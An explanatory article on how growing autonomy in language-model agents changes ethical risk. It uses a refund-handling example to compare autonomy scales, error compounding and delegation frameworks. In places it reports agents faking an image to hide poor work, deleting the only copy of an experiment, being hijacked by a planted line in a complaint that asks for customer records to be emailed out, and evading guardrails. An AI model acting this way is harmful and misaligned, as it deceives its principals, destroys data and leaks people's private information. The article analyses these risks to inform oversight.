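# How growing autonomy in language-model agents changes ethical risk

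## What it means for a language model to act on someone's behalf

A language model is a program that has learned from very large amounts of text to produce more text, and without tools it can do nothing else. An AI agent is software in which a language model plans a series of actions towards a goal set by a person and uses tools to carry them out. Companies began to market agents widely at the end of 2024. Agents now write and test software, sort customers' requests and book restaurant tables, often taking many steps without a person approving each one. When language models only produced text, a person had to act on that text before it could affect the world. An agent may act without that person, and most of the ethical argument about agents concerns the consequences.

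Researchers and companies have not agreed on a definition of an AI agent. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) traces the disagreement back to the 1970s and compares two companies' current definitions. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf". Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, defines them as systems in which language models direct their own processes and tool use. Only OpenAI's definition mentions the person or organisation the agent acts for, whom lawyers and economists call the principal.

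### How an agent works

Suppose a customer tells an online shop that a $180 coffee machine arrived with a cracked water tank. The customer writes 34 days after delivery, but the shop promises refunds for only 30 days. An employee passes the message to an agent and tells it to settle the complaint. The agent's language model receives this goal and a list of tools for using the order records, refund policy, courier tracking data, payment system and mailbox. The model writes a short plan and then a tool call, which is text that names a tool and gives the details it needs, such as the order number. The model cannot run the tool itself, so an ordinary program runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next.

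The order record shows the delivery date, so the model next fetches the policy. The policy leaves late claims to the staff's discretion, so the model then fetches the tracking data, which show that the courier dropped the parcel. The model keeps using each result to decide its next step until it writes a closing message with no tool call, the budget for the task runs out, or somebody interrupts.

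A chatbot given the same complaint would write a paragraph of advice and perhaps draft a reply. The employee would still have to look up the order, judge the advice, make the payment and send the letter. Bad advice does no harm until someone acts on it, and that person has a chance to notice that it is bad first.

Developers supply an agent's loop and tools, but nobody can write out its steps beforehand, because each result shapes the next step. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) builds this into its definition of an agent as software that can make plans to fit its context, in surroundings where the same action does not always have the same result.

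Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that Claude Code, the company's agent for programmers, worked for a median of about 45 seconds between a human input and its next stop. The longest 0.1% of these stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Claude Code often stopped on its own, most commonly to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of such stops) and sometimes to get approval or confirmation (11%). These figures are already old, as Anthropic's product page for *Claude Fable 5.2*, a model from November 2026, describes engineering work that runs for days, with one lead agent coordinating more than a thousand others.

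### How much paid work agents can finish

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) measures how often an agent's work is good enough to sell. Its 240 projects include architectural plans, animations, product designs and data analyses, and most are past jobs by freelancers on the platform Upwork. Each project includes the client's brief, the files the client supplied and the professional's finished work, which took a median of 11.5 hours. The agent gets the brief and the files. Human evaluators then compare its work with the professional's and judge whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned job. The automation rate is the percentage of projects on which the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's.

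In October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5% on the index. Less than eight months later, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, an update from the Center for AI Safety, which developed the index with one other organisation, put Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 at 15.8%. Anthropic announced that model's successor, Claude Fable 5.2, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* on November 9, 2026, and lists it at 41.3%, about double the figure for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

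Better models probably account for only part of the rise. By the time of its update, the Center for AI Safety was giving agents up to 24 hours per project, a computer with more than 30 professional applications, and a separate "critic" agent that reviewed each piece of work and sent it back for revision, which improved results. The index leaves out projects that require dealing with people, so it would not include the coffee machine. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on the everyday tasks of the research group Epoch AI and found that none met the group's standard for an employee.

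Being able to hand over two projects in five saves a great deal of work, but the client would send back the other three and may struggle to tell in advance which those will be. When the Center for AI Safety sorted projects by how long they had taken a professional, the agents' success rate did not fall as the hours went up. The agents failed at transcribing music, but they took minutes to make some digital art that would take a person hours.

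### Two scales of autonomy

How much an agent should do unsupervised is a separate question from how capable it is. People can require a highly capable agent to ask permission at every step, or let a poor one run all night unsupervised. Autonomy, meaning how much an agent decides and does without a person's input, therefore needs its own measure, and two are influential.

Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face define five levels of autonomy by how much a program's course depends on the model's output.

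| Level | What the model settles | The program in outline | What people still control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about the program's course | Print the model's output | Everything |
| Router | Which ready-made path runs, and when | If the model's answer is yes, take path A; otherwise path B | How each path works |
| Tool call | How a function runs: which tool, with which inputs | Run the chosen tool with the chosen inputs | What the program does |
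| Multi-step agent | Which functions run, when, how, and whether to go on | As long as the model's answer is "continue", run the next step | Which functions exist |
| Fully autonomous agent | The functions themselves | Write new code for the request, then run it | Nothing |

The refund loop is in the fourth row. The last row covers any model that creates and runs new code, but the paper's text uses "fully autonomous" only for systems that can do so "beyond predefined constraints". Many agents write code within limits set by their developers, so they fit the table's description but not the text's. The difference matters because Mitchell and colleagues argue that risk to people rises with each level and that nobody should build the last one.

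*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) focuses on the user instead. It defines autonomy as how far developers designed an agent to operate without the user's involvement, and names five levels after the user's remaining role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The model, tools and request can stay the same at every level, so the paper treats the level as a choice developers can make differently for different tasks. Its example is a research report on the economics of generative AI, but the coffee machine shows more clearly who decides what.

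As operator, the employee does the job and makes every decision about the customer, and the agent helps when asked. The employee reads the policy and decides that a dropped parcel deserves an exception. The agent may summarise the tracking data or suggest a sentence for the reply, but it doesn't pay or send anything unless told to.

As collaborators, the employee and the agent share the work. The agent drafts a plan, and the employee rewrites it so that the agent handles the records and the payment form while the employee decides about the exception. They work at the same time in files that both can change, and the employee can take over the agent's share at any moment. Each makes the decisions in their own share of the work, but the employee has the final say on how it is divided.

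When the employee acts as a consultant, the agent runs the case and asks the employee for guidance. For example, it might ask whether the shop forgives late claims when the courier is at fault. If the employee says yes, the agent applies that policy, chooses a full refund over a replacement, and writes the letter. The employee can comment, pause the run or ask for changes, but may not be able to edit the work directly.

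An approver hears from the agent only when the agent is stuck or reaches an action that needs consent. Suppose the employee requires consent for payments above $100. By the time the agent sends a request, it has already found that the claim qualifies and chosen the remedy, so the employee decides only whether to pay $180. Nobody at the shop has weighed the late date against the dropped parcel. Worse, if the agent had decided against the customer, it would not have requested a payment, and no employee would have seen the case.

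When an employee is only an observer, the agent reads the complaint, pays or declines the refund, and writes to the customer. The employee has a log of what the agent did and an emergency switch that stops everything. The switch would prevent later refunds, but it wouldn't help this customer, whose case the agent has already decided.

As the levels are defined, the employee's role shrinks a little at each one. In this example, though, the decision that matters most to the customer passes from the employee to the agent in a single step, between consultant and approver, while a person is still approving actions. Neither scale accounts for the customer, who is not the agent's user and may not know the agent exists.

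Mitchell and colleagues measure what the software controls, while Feng and colleagues measure what the person still does, so an agent can rank high on one scale and low on the other. Claude Code writes and runs new code, which places it in or near the last row of the table. Anthropic notes that by default it also asks the user to approve each action, so the user keeps a large role. In a much simpler refund program, a model reads each complaint and outputs "pay" or "refuse", and ordinary code does the rest overnight. This program is a router, only the second of the table's five levels, but the employee is at most an observer. Feng and colleagues give a similar example, an agent whose only tool is a calculator but which runs constantly in the background without supervision. A ban on systems in the last row of the table would not cover the refund router, although for the person with the cracked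 tank the router is more autonomous than Claude Code.

Measuring the user's involvement is harder than reading code. Feng and colleagues propose a test that begins with no human help and adds a little more each round (approvals, then consultation, and so on) until the agent reaches a set score. The least help it needs to reach that score determines its autonomy level. This test fits poorly with their own definition, which treats autonomy as a matter of design. An agent that passes without help would count as fully autonomous even if its developers had built it to ask permission at every step. The test therefore seems to measure how much autonomy an agent could handle, which is closer to capability than to design.

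In both of these senses, "autonomy" is an engineering term. Philosophers since Kant have mostly used the word for self-government, the capacity to live by principles one has made one's own, and they usually explain action by an agent's beliefs, desires and reasons. Mitchell and colleagues point out that AI agents are not known to have such mental states, and they doubt that the software has agency in the philosophical sense. Feng and colleagues use "intention" more loosely, for any impetus to act, in people or in programs. The refund router can run unattended without having mental states. Calling it autonomous does not imply that it has free will or moral standing, and saying that an AI agent "decides" means only that the program's output determines what happens next.

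### Delegation, oversight and emergent behaviour

An agent built on a language model inherits the model's faults, such as confident errors. According to Mitchell and colleagues, acting raises further issues, including the delegation of decisions, the role of human oversight and the potential for emergent behaviour.

Delegation means handing over a task together with some authority to decide how to do it. An operator delegates typing and summarising, while an approver has delegated the judgement about the late claim, perhaps without meaning to. Agents can also delegate. The lead agent that coordinates a thousand others hands out parts of its task, and those agents may hand out parts of theirs. Each delegation in this chain adds a step between the principal's wishes and the action.

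Human oversight covers all the ways in which people monitor, approve, correct or stop what a system does. A system has a human in the loop if it cannot proceed until a person approves or takes part. Anthropic used its own model to classify 998,481 tool calls by its customers' agents and found that 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some form. Only 0.8% of the calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. The share of tasks that include an irreversible action could be higher, because one task can involve many calls. A refund that took ten lookups and one email to the customer would count as ten reversible actions and one irreversible one.

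Having a human in the loop also doesn't guarantee a competent check, because evaluating a finished project takes skill. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for the Remote Labor Index, and it passed 17.9% of the projects by OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Human evaluators who opened and inspected the files passed 6.25%. An employee with thirty seconds for each approval might be no more accurate than the automated judge.

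Emergent behaviour is behaviour that nobody specified. It can be an action by one agent that its principal did not request. One project in the index called for a floor plan and photorealistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 built a misshapen 3D model of the room, then used an image generator to make a more attractive picture to accompany it. Nobody had asked it to fake the picture, and anyone who opened the 3D file could discover that it had.

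The other meaning is a pattern that arises among many agents. If customers also have agents, those agents might try different complaints and keep the wordings that bring refunds. The shops' agents might then start to treat any mention of a cracked tank as unreliable, even when it is true. Each agent may be doing just what its principal asked, and an inspector who read any one agent's log might find nothing wrong.

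## The view that risk rises with autonomy and full autonomy should not be built

Mitchell and colleagues think people can go on building AI agents but should not build fully autonomous ones. Their argument has five premises:

1. The more autonomous an agent is, the more control people have given up to it.
2. The more control people give up, the more risk they face.
3. Some of these risks are to safety. They include loss of life, and an unsafe agent also makes breaches of privacy and security more likely.
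4. An agent that can write and run any code at all could override human control, and nothing would then limit the harm.
5. Full autonomy has no clear benefit to set against this, while agents that leave people some control offer a better balance of benefit and risk.

The paper's scale measures autonomy by how much the model's output determines, so more autonomy means giving up control almost by definition. Whether this puts people at more risk is a question of fact, and most of the paper is about that question. The paper also finds no philosophical reason to value agency in software for its own sake.

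### Fourteen values

Mitchell and colleagues gathered statements about agents from research papers, product pages, industry surveys, case studies and news articles. They identified 14 recurring values for which the sources described benefits, risks or both, then judged how increasing autonomy affects each one. Some risks come from the underlying language model and exist even at the lowest level of autonomy, while others grow as autonomy increases. For some values, more autonomy brings more benefit as well as more risk.

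| Effect of more autonomy | Values |
|---|---|
| Raises the risk | Flexibility, privacy, safety, security |
| Raises a risk that the language model already carries | Accuracy, consistency, humanlikeness, trust, truthfulness |
| Brings both benefit and risk | Assistiveness, efficiency, relevance |
| Brings both, on top of a risk that the language model already carries | Equity, sustainability |

By this count, autonomy raises risk on nine values and has mixed effects on five. A fuller table in the paper's appendix moves equity to the first group and humanlikeness to the second.

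Safety matters most to the argument. Robots could spare people danger by defusing bombs or clearing poisons. But an agent may combine individually harmless actions into a harmful sequence, or create a process that gets around a guardrail. An agent that uses a computer's ordinary screen can also do what its user could, such as delete files or spend money on a stored credit card, without setting off any warning. Mitchell and colleagues conclude that risk rises with autonomy because guardrails cover only what people anticipated, and a more autonomous agent can create more processes outside them.

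The paper distinguishes the security risks of full autonomy from those of lower levels. At lower levels, developers control the code an agent can access, so they can, for example, block it from communicating with outsiders. A fully autonomous agent writes its own code and may open a breach that no developer foresaw. But attackers can also do a lot of damage at lower levels. One of the paper's examples is hijacking, in which an outsider's instructions cause an agent to leak confidential information. A complaint to a shop could include a line telling the shop's agent to email other customers' records to the sender. An agent with access to a mailbox and the order records could do this without any new code.

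An agent that organises someone's day may need their calendar, contacts and messages, and a single leak can then expose all of them. The paper lists privacy among the risks that autonomy raises, but much of the privacy risk seems to come from how much the agent can access. An agent that asks before every action but can read a whole mailbox could leak more than the overnight refund program, which runs alone but reads one complaint at a time.

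An agent saves more time as it takes on more kinds of task, but only if it is accurate. An inaccurate agent's errors spread from step to step, and people may then spend more time finding and fixing them than the agent saved.

All these ratings are the four authors' judgements. They did not measure how often agents cause harm at any level, and many of their sources are marketing, which describes what a seller hopes an agent will do. They write that they know of no rigorous work on the consistency of agents, so they extrapolate from studies of language models. Their analysis describes plausible ways autonomy could cause harm, but it can't show how fast the risk rises or whether the top level is much worse than the one below.

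### Four marks of agency

The warning itself is older. Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, urged people to anticipate the harms of such systems when agents built on language models were mostly experiments, and Mitchell and colleagues credit them for it. They do not try to say exactly what an agent is. Instead they list four marks, and the more of these a system shows, the more agency it has:

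- **Underspecification:** how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it.
- **Directness of impact:** how far its actions affect the world with no person in between.
- **Goal-directedness:** how far it acts as if its designers had built it to achieve one measurable objective.
- **Long-term planning:** how far it makes decisions that depend on one another over time, or predictions about the distant future.

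In these terms, autonomy is mostly directness of impact, and a system can have it without much agency. Chan and colleagues give the example of factory robots, which may run for long periods without an operator but affect only the product they make. Similarly, the overnight refund program pays people directly but follows a fixed procedure and plans nothing. The agent in the coffee machine case works out its own steps, so it has more of the other characteristics of agency, even if an employee must approve the payment.

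Some of the harms they foresee do not come from any single bad action. They cite evidence that one rent-setting algorithm may have raised housing costs across the United States, although each rent it set was a small matter. Institutions might also hand over one function after another to AI systems until nobody understands the systems' decisions, or until the few companies that own the systems hold most of the power. Approving actions one at a time would probably not prevent these harms, because each one could look reasonable.

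### Why errors compound

In *Through the Chat Window and Into the Real World*, Toner, Bansemer and colleagues (2024) describe asking an early agent to reserve a particular book at a particular library branch in Washington. The agent reserved the wrong book at the wrong branch. They point out that if an agent can fail at every step, a task with more steps is more likely to fail.

Suppose an agent has a 1% chance of making an error at each step. The chance that it gets 50 steps right in a row is 0.99^50, or about 61%, so the chance of at least one error is about 39%. The chance of at least one error is about 10% over 10 steps and about 87% over 200.

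This calculation assumes that the steps are independent, so each has a 1% chance of being wrong whatever happened before it. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same formula and also assume that the model never corrects a mistake, so one error ruins the whole task. Their conclusion is hopeful, because a gain of less than one percentage point in accuracy per step can make the feasible task ten times as long. By their formula, a model that gets 99% of steps right has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, and one that gets 99.9% right has the same chance at about 693 steps.

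In practice, agents' errors are not independent. Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, studied 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, carried out tasks in a computer terminal or analysed biological data. For the software and terminal tasks, they had labels showing whether each step was correct. In one of these two kinds of task, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time after a correct step and 40.4% of the time after a wrong one. In the other, the figures were 5.3% and 58.1%.

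When errors cluster, assuming they are independent overstates how many runs go wrong and understates how many errors those runs contain. If the average error rate stays at 1% per step but each wrong step has a 40% chance of leading to another, the share of 50-step runs with any error falls from 39% to about 27%. The runs that do go wrong contain about 1.9 errors on average, up from 1.3.

This may be partly because models imitate their own mistakes. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that paired words with numbers, then told them at each turn which words' numbers to add to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. When the researchers planted errors in the record of earlier turns, the models made more errors in later ones. Larger models had the same problem, but models that reasoned at length before answering did not. Rahman and colleagues still found clusters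 of errors in the runs they studied, which included more recent models. On a real computer, a wrong action also changes the files that later steps depend on, so even a model that ignores its past mistakes may have to work with their results.

In 30.5% of the runs with a mistake, the agent still completed the task. Agents repairing software often missed their own errors but recovered because the environment gave them detailed feedback. Agents working in a terminal were more likely to notice that something was wrong but stay stuck.

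The number of steps an agent can handle also varies by setting. *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage* (2026), a study of where agents break down, notes that agents controlling a body can fail abruptly after a few actions, while web agents cope with a similar number.

Developers can also design systems to keep errors from compounding. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) reports success with splitting a task into the smallest possible steps so that errors are easier to catch. This method suits work whose steps people can lay out beforehand, but they often can't do that for the work they give to agents.

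### Which parts of the risk autonomy raises

An error does harm only if nothing stops it, and some errors do far more harm than others. The harm to expect on average is roughly the product of four quantities:

expected harm = number of actions × chance of error per action × chance that nothing stops the error × average harm of an error that gets through

Suppose the shop's agent handles 1,000 complaints a month and wrongly pays 1% of them. An employee catches half of these mistakes, and each of the rest costs $180. The expected loss is 1,000 × 0.01 × 0.5 × $180, or $900 a month. If the employee stops checking, the loss doubles to $1,800. If the shop then lets the agent handle ten times as many complaints, it reaches $18,000. A model that made a tenth as many errors would bring it back to $1,800.

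Autonomy almost by definition makes an error more likely to go unstopped, because a person has fewer chances to step in. How much more likely depends on how many errors people were catching before. Long runs can also weaken the limits that people set at the start. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long-running agents, describes how software that compresses an agent's growing record can silently drop a safety rule that has not come up for a while. For example, an agent could lose an instruction to ask before paying more than $100.

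A more autonomous agent usually also takes more actions, since human attention no longer limits the number, but each action is not necessarily more likely to be wrong. For example, whether a person reviews an agent's refund decision doesn't change how good the original decision was. Errors may build up over a long run, but a person doing the same work would also make some.

The harm an error does depends mainly on what the agent can reach. Mitchell and colleagues note that an agent connected to a bank account could drain it, but a cap on payments would limit the loss however autonomous the agent was. An agent that can write new code may use it to reach things nobody thought to protect. In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, an agent short of disk space deleted the only copy of a long experiment, and the benchmark still scored the run as a success.

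Risk rises with autonomy if everything else about a system stays the same, but a more autonomous system may not be riskier than a different, less autonomous one. For example, an agent that runs all day with only a calculator is safer than one that can move money with permission. The formula also fits slow, collective harms badly, because a million small rent increases can together do damage that no one would find by adding up the harm of each.

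### Which agents a ban would cover

The paper's two definitions of full autonomy lead to very different bans. If an agent is fully autonomous whenever it can write and run new code, the ban covers ordinary coding agents, and it is hard to believe that these have no clear benefit. If it must also be able to do this beyond predefined constraints, the ban may not cover a coding agent that can change only one folder. Lassiter and Bent write that fully autonomous agents are not yet in operation, which is plausible only under a narrow definition like the second.

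The security analysis in the argument against full autonomy depends on an agent's ability to write new code, which coding agents have. The worst entries in the appendix, however, assume that people have lost all control of the agent. One describes a fully autonomous agent acting on fictional scenarios "without possibility of verification or correction". That follows if the agent is beyond all control, but people can read, test and delete a coding agent's program.

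*AI Must not be Fully Autonomous* (Adewumi, Alkhaled and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion using a third definition, in which a fully autonomous system develops its own objectives and has no responsible human oversight. An agent fixing a bug assigned by a programmer would not qualify, however much code it wrote.

It is also unclear what it would mean not to develop fully autonomous agents. If autonomy is a design choice, as Feng and colleagues hold, a ban would have to govern how people set up and use agents, including when users switch off the approvals.

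### The nuclear false alarm

Mitchell and colleagues end with a lesson from 1980, when computers falsely indicated that over 2,000 Soviet missiles were heading for North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, and people discovered the mistake only by comparing different warning systems.

They cite an article by the news agency UPI (2019), which is mainly about another false alarm, on November 9, 1979, when a simulated attack from a drill appeared on the live warning system. But their details fit June 3, 1980. The U.S. Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memo from the defense secretary to President Carter, records that a display at Strategic Air Command showed 2 missiles, then 200, then 2,020. Bomber crews went to their aircraft and started the engines. Others have also mixed up the two events, or at least disagree about them. For example, the national security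 adviser was told of 2,200 missiles in a night-time call, which Kimball (2019) dates to June 1980 and the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012) dates to November 1979.

The date is correct, but the comparison with autonomous agents is weaker. In *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (1980), US senators Hart and Goldwater blame a faulty chip in a device that sent messages between command posts. The device made no decisions about how to respond, and only trained personnel could order any action. The senators conclude that the country did not come close to nuclear war.

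Staff at the command posts recognised the error within minutes. Satellites and radars showed no launches, and the numbers followed no logical pattern and differed between posts. The incident supports giving people the authority to refuse, but it also shows that they need information from outside the system they are checking. An employee who approves a refund after reading only the agent's summary has nothing to compare it with.

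Even with that information available, Strategic Air Command's duty officer had instructions to alert the crews at any indication of attack. New instructions issued after the false alarms required the officer, under most conditions, to compare the two sources of data first. The National Security Archive also reports that Stanford professor Scott Sagan argued officials might have reacted more dangerously if the alarm had come during a political crisis.

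### The case for full autonomy

Mitchell and colleagues report that supporters of full autonomy argue that building complete agents would help people understand human intelligence, and that powerful AI could make up for human error and irrationality. Others expect artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with roughly human abilities across most tasks, to be fully autonomous if anyone achieves it. On that view, a ban would hinder a technology that might help with climate change and hunger and bring large economic gains. Mitchell and colleagues reply that if people develop such a system, they should always keep some control over it.

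That reply works if a system under human control could deliver most of the same benefits, but it does not address human error. A person who can stop an agent's mistakes can also block its correct decisions, and if the agent were reliable enough, the interventions might do more harm than good. Chan and colleagues also suggest that a system with fewer instructions can search a wider range of solutions. Their example is a confusing-looking move that the Go program AlphaGo made in the match it won against the champion Lee Sedol. In their appendix, Mitchell and colleagues list possible "breakthrough solutions" to environmental problems as a benefit of full autonomy. Their claim that there is no clear benefit is easier to defend if it means that no benefit clearly outweighs the risks.

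Adewumi and colleagues address a harder case, the argument that militaries may use fully autonomous weapons that reliably follow the laws of war. They object that its author does not say whose laws these are or how anyone could confirm that the weapons comply. The demand for proof is reasonable where a mistake would kill someone. But better testing could one day meet that demand, so it does not by itself justify their refusal to put a time limit on the ban.

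A permanent ban needs a reason that would hold even if agents made fewer mistakes than people. Chan and colleagues come closest to giving one. They argue that a community governs itself only if its members understand why decisions are made, so handing important decisions to systems that nobody understands would be a loss even if the decisions were good. This argument applies much more to taxation or criminal justice than to decisions about a cracked water tank, so their proposal is narrower than a ban on development. They suggest society could agree on a threshold of agency and keep systems above it out of some consequential sectors, such as energy, finance, health care, criminal justice and the military.

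## The view that autonomy should be set task by task

Keeping highly agentic systems out of health care or finance would also keep them from routine work there, such as booking appointments. In *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind propose setting an agent's autonomy separately for each task and adjusting it as the task goes on. They would accept full autonomy only with mechanisms that keep the task safe, and they suggest that people may never want to trust agents with moral decisions.

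### What delegation hands over

Delegation, in their sense, requires more than splitting a job into parts and giving the parts to agents. It also transfers authority, responsibility and accountability. Authority includes powers such as making an exception for a late claim. Responsibility is the duty to see the case through, and accountability means having to answer for the result.

Software can't answer for a result the way an employee can, so the paper relies heavily on contracts. A person or agent taking on a task would put down a deposit and could lose it if the work was bad. An agent's deposit would have to come from a person or company behind it.

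### Properties of a task

The framework describes each task by eleven properties: complexity, criticality, uncertainty, duration, cost, resource requirements, constraints, verifiability, reversibility, contextuality (how much sensitive background information the task needs) and subjectivity. Four of them most directly affect how much autonomy is safe.

Criticality is how important a task is and how bad failure would be. Uncertainty covers ambiguous inputs or surroundings and doubt about whether the task will succeed. Verifiability is how easily someone can check the result. For example, a computer can check a mathematical proof, while an expert has to spend time checking open-ended research. Reversibility is how far people can undo the effects. An employee can throw away a draft email but can't take back one that a customer has read.

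These properties fit the formula for expected harm quite well. Uncertainty raises the chance of an error, verifiability lowers the chance that nothing stops it, and criticality and reversibility determine how much harm it does. The formula's remaining quantity, the number of actions, is not among the eleven properties. It matters because an agent that misreads a refund policy may repeat a small mistake ten thousand times.

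Tomašev and colleagues give no weights or scores for combining the properties, but they do specify what to do in extreme cases. An agent can have standing permission for routine tasks that are reversible and not critical. For high-stakes tasks, it should get access only for as long as the task takes and, where appropriate, only after a person approves. If a task is short, predictable and unimportant, the agent can skip the whole procedure, which may take more effort than the task is worth.

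People may decide differently when they choose for themselves what to delegate. *Delegating or Doing?* (2026), a study of when users hand work to an agent, cites earlier research on four factors in people's willingness to delegate: motivation, difficulty, risk and trust. Of the four, trust was the most strongly linked to their preferences.

### An email, a refund and a database

Suppose the shop is deciding how much autonomy to give its agent on three tasks. The last is deleting a production database, the live database that the business runs on.

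| | Drafting an email | Issuing a $180 refund | Deleting a production database |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criticality | Low | Modest for the shop, higher for the customer | Very high |
| Uncertainty | Some, about facts and tone | Low for a clear claim, higher for a late one | High, if nobody knows what still depends on it |
| Verifiability | High, if someone reads the draft | High for the amount, lower for the fairness of the decision | Low beforehand, when checking matters |
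| Reversibility | Full | Partial | None without a good backup |
| Suitable autonomy | Writes alone | Pays clear claims up to a limit and consults on the rest | Prepares the deletion, which a person then decides on |

An agent can draft emails alone because mistakes in a draft do little harm and an employee will read it anyway. Sending the email is a different task. Tomašev and colleagues give it as an example of an irreversible task, so permission to draft should not include permission to send.

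They do not discuss refunds, which fall in the middle. The shop can ask for a mistaken payment back, but the customer may have spent it. If a claim arrives on time and the courier's record confirms the damage, the decision needs little judgement, so the agent could pay up to a limit and an employee could check a sample of cases afterwards. The sample should include refusals, because an employee who only approves payments would never see them. A late claim needs more judgement, so the agent should consult the employee before deciding.

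Deleting the database is the easiest case, since a mistake would be disastrous and permanent. The agent can still list the programs that use the database, test the backup and write the command. A person then decides whether to run it and, if so, gives the agent access for that one action only.

A backup would change this rating, but perhaps by less than the shop expects. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring something exactly. There must be a full record of the earlier state, the person or organisation must be able to restore it without outside help, and no outsider may have seen or acted on the change. A backup from midnight would fail the first condition if the shop has taken orders since. Restoring can also do damage. Waghmare and Sufi found that removing a table an agent had created could also erase a row that someone had added later, while making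 the database look exactly as it did at the start. Reversibility therefore depends on the shop's arrangements as well as on the task.

### Ideas borrowed from organisations

Tomašev and colleagues take several ideas from research on how companies decide whom to trust with which tasks. One is the principal-agent problem, which arises when someone delegates a task to a person whose motives differ from their own. According to the paper, most current AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, but a badly chosen objective can have a similar effect. If the shop judges its agent by how many complaints it closes, the agent may refuse doubtful claims because a refusal closes a case quickly. The problem could get worse when agents deal with other people's agents. The courier's agent, for example, might play down the damage to the parcel.

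Span of control is the number of workers one manager can supervise well. For agents, it is the number one person can oversee without getting too tired or missing too many errors. An employee might manage fifty agents that draft emails but only two that work on live databases. According to the paper, which gives no figures, the right number depends on the task and on how much reliability is worth.

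The term "authority gradient" comes from aviation, where a large gap in rank or experience can stop a junior crew member from questioning a senior one. Language models tend to agree with whoever instructs them. An agent told to clear out old customer records may therefore start deleting when it should ask which records count as old. The gap can also lead the one giving orders to misjudge what the other can do, as when a capable lead agent gives a weaker agent a task that is too hard for it.

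A worker's zone of indifference is the range of instructions the worker carries out without thinking about them. An agent's zone is roughly everything its safety training and instructions do not forbid. Suppose the shop's owner asks an agent to cut storage costs. That agent asks a second to remove unused data, and the second tells a third to delete a database nobody has opened for a month. Each instruction looks ordinary, but the database holds the tax records. Tomašev and colleagues want agents to notice when a permitted request is ambiguous enough to question or to refer to a person.

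The framework is based on contingency theory, which holds that the best way to organise work depends on the circumstances. The shop can use fixed checks for routine changes of address. During a product recall, when it receives many unfamiliar complaints, it would do better to have its agent ask for help whenever a case looks strange.

### Human control in long chains

In its section on ethics, the paper warns that people may keep formal authority over decisions while no longer thinking about them. At worst, an organisation puts an expert into the process merely to take the blame for outcomes the expert can't control, a position known as a moral crumple zone. The paper proposes making oversight deliberately harder when a case is uncertain or unexpected, by requiring the overseer to give reasons or step in. Unimportant or predictable tasks would run without interruption. People who received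 too many requests would learn to approve them without looking, so the remedy works only if the system can identify which cases deserve attention.

Overseers also need to stay good at the work they judge. Tomašev and colleagues suggest occasionally giving people tasks that an agent could do more efficiently, so that they keep their skills and junior staff can learn.

Longer chains make it harder to say who should answer for a result. The owner who asked for lower storage costs can't reasonably inspect what the third agent did. The paper proposes "liability firebreaks", points fixed in advance where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the human principal to renew its authority. A permanent record would show who delegated what to whom. Each agent would also check the next one's work and send a signed report back up the chain. An agent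 could pass on only the access the next one needs, so the third agent in the storage example could have been allowed to read the database but not delete it.

A signature shows who wrote a report and that nobody has altered it, but not whether the report is true. If the second agent misses an error in the third agent's work, the owner receives a report that is validly signed but wrong.

### Certificates for autonomy

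Setting autonomy task by task depends on Feng and colleagues' view that autonomy is a design choice, separate from capability. They match levels of autonomy to kinds of work. For high-stakes work that needs expertise, they recommend keeping the user in charge, and for work with many low-stakes decisions, they recommend agents that consult the user only for approval. Leaving the user as an observer might be justified if the agent works in a closed environment, or if human intervention demonstrably makes the result worse.

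They propose certifying that choice with an autonomy certificate, which would state the highest level at which an agent can operate with a particular model, set of tools and environment. To get one, the developer would give a third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", meaning evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The third party, which could be a government agency, a nonprofit or a company, would run its own private tests and then issue the certificate or ask for changes. A new tool or environment would require a renewal, so a certificate for the shop's agent to handle complaints would lapse if the developer gave the agent a tool for changing the customer database.

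A certificate covers an agent rather than a task, so it can only set a ceiling on autonomy. The shop would still have to decide how much autonomy to allow for each task within that limit. An agent's level is also an imperfect guide to its danger. Feng and colleagues compare an agent that can earn money alone with one that first needs a single, simple approval, and conclude that their risks are similar. Still, others have begun to use the levels. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating agents that organisations build for themselves, adopts all five levels and requires stricter controls at the higher ones.

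### Rating a task in advance

Someone has to rate a task before knowing how it will go. Tomašev and colleagues respond with "contract-first decomposition", the rule that nobody should delegate a task without a precise way to check the result. If a task is too subjective or costly to check, the system should split it into smaller parts until each can be checked. *DelegateEval* (2026) extends this idea to evaluating whole agent platforms. The rule suits software, where automated tests can check each part. It helps less with the late refund, because someone must still judge whether the customer deserves an exception, however finely the shop divides the case.

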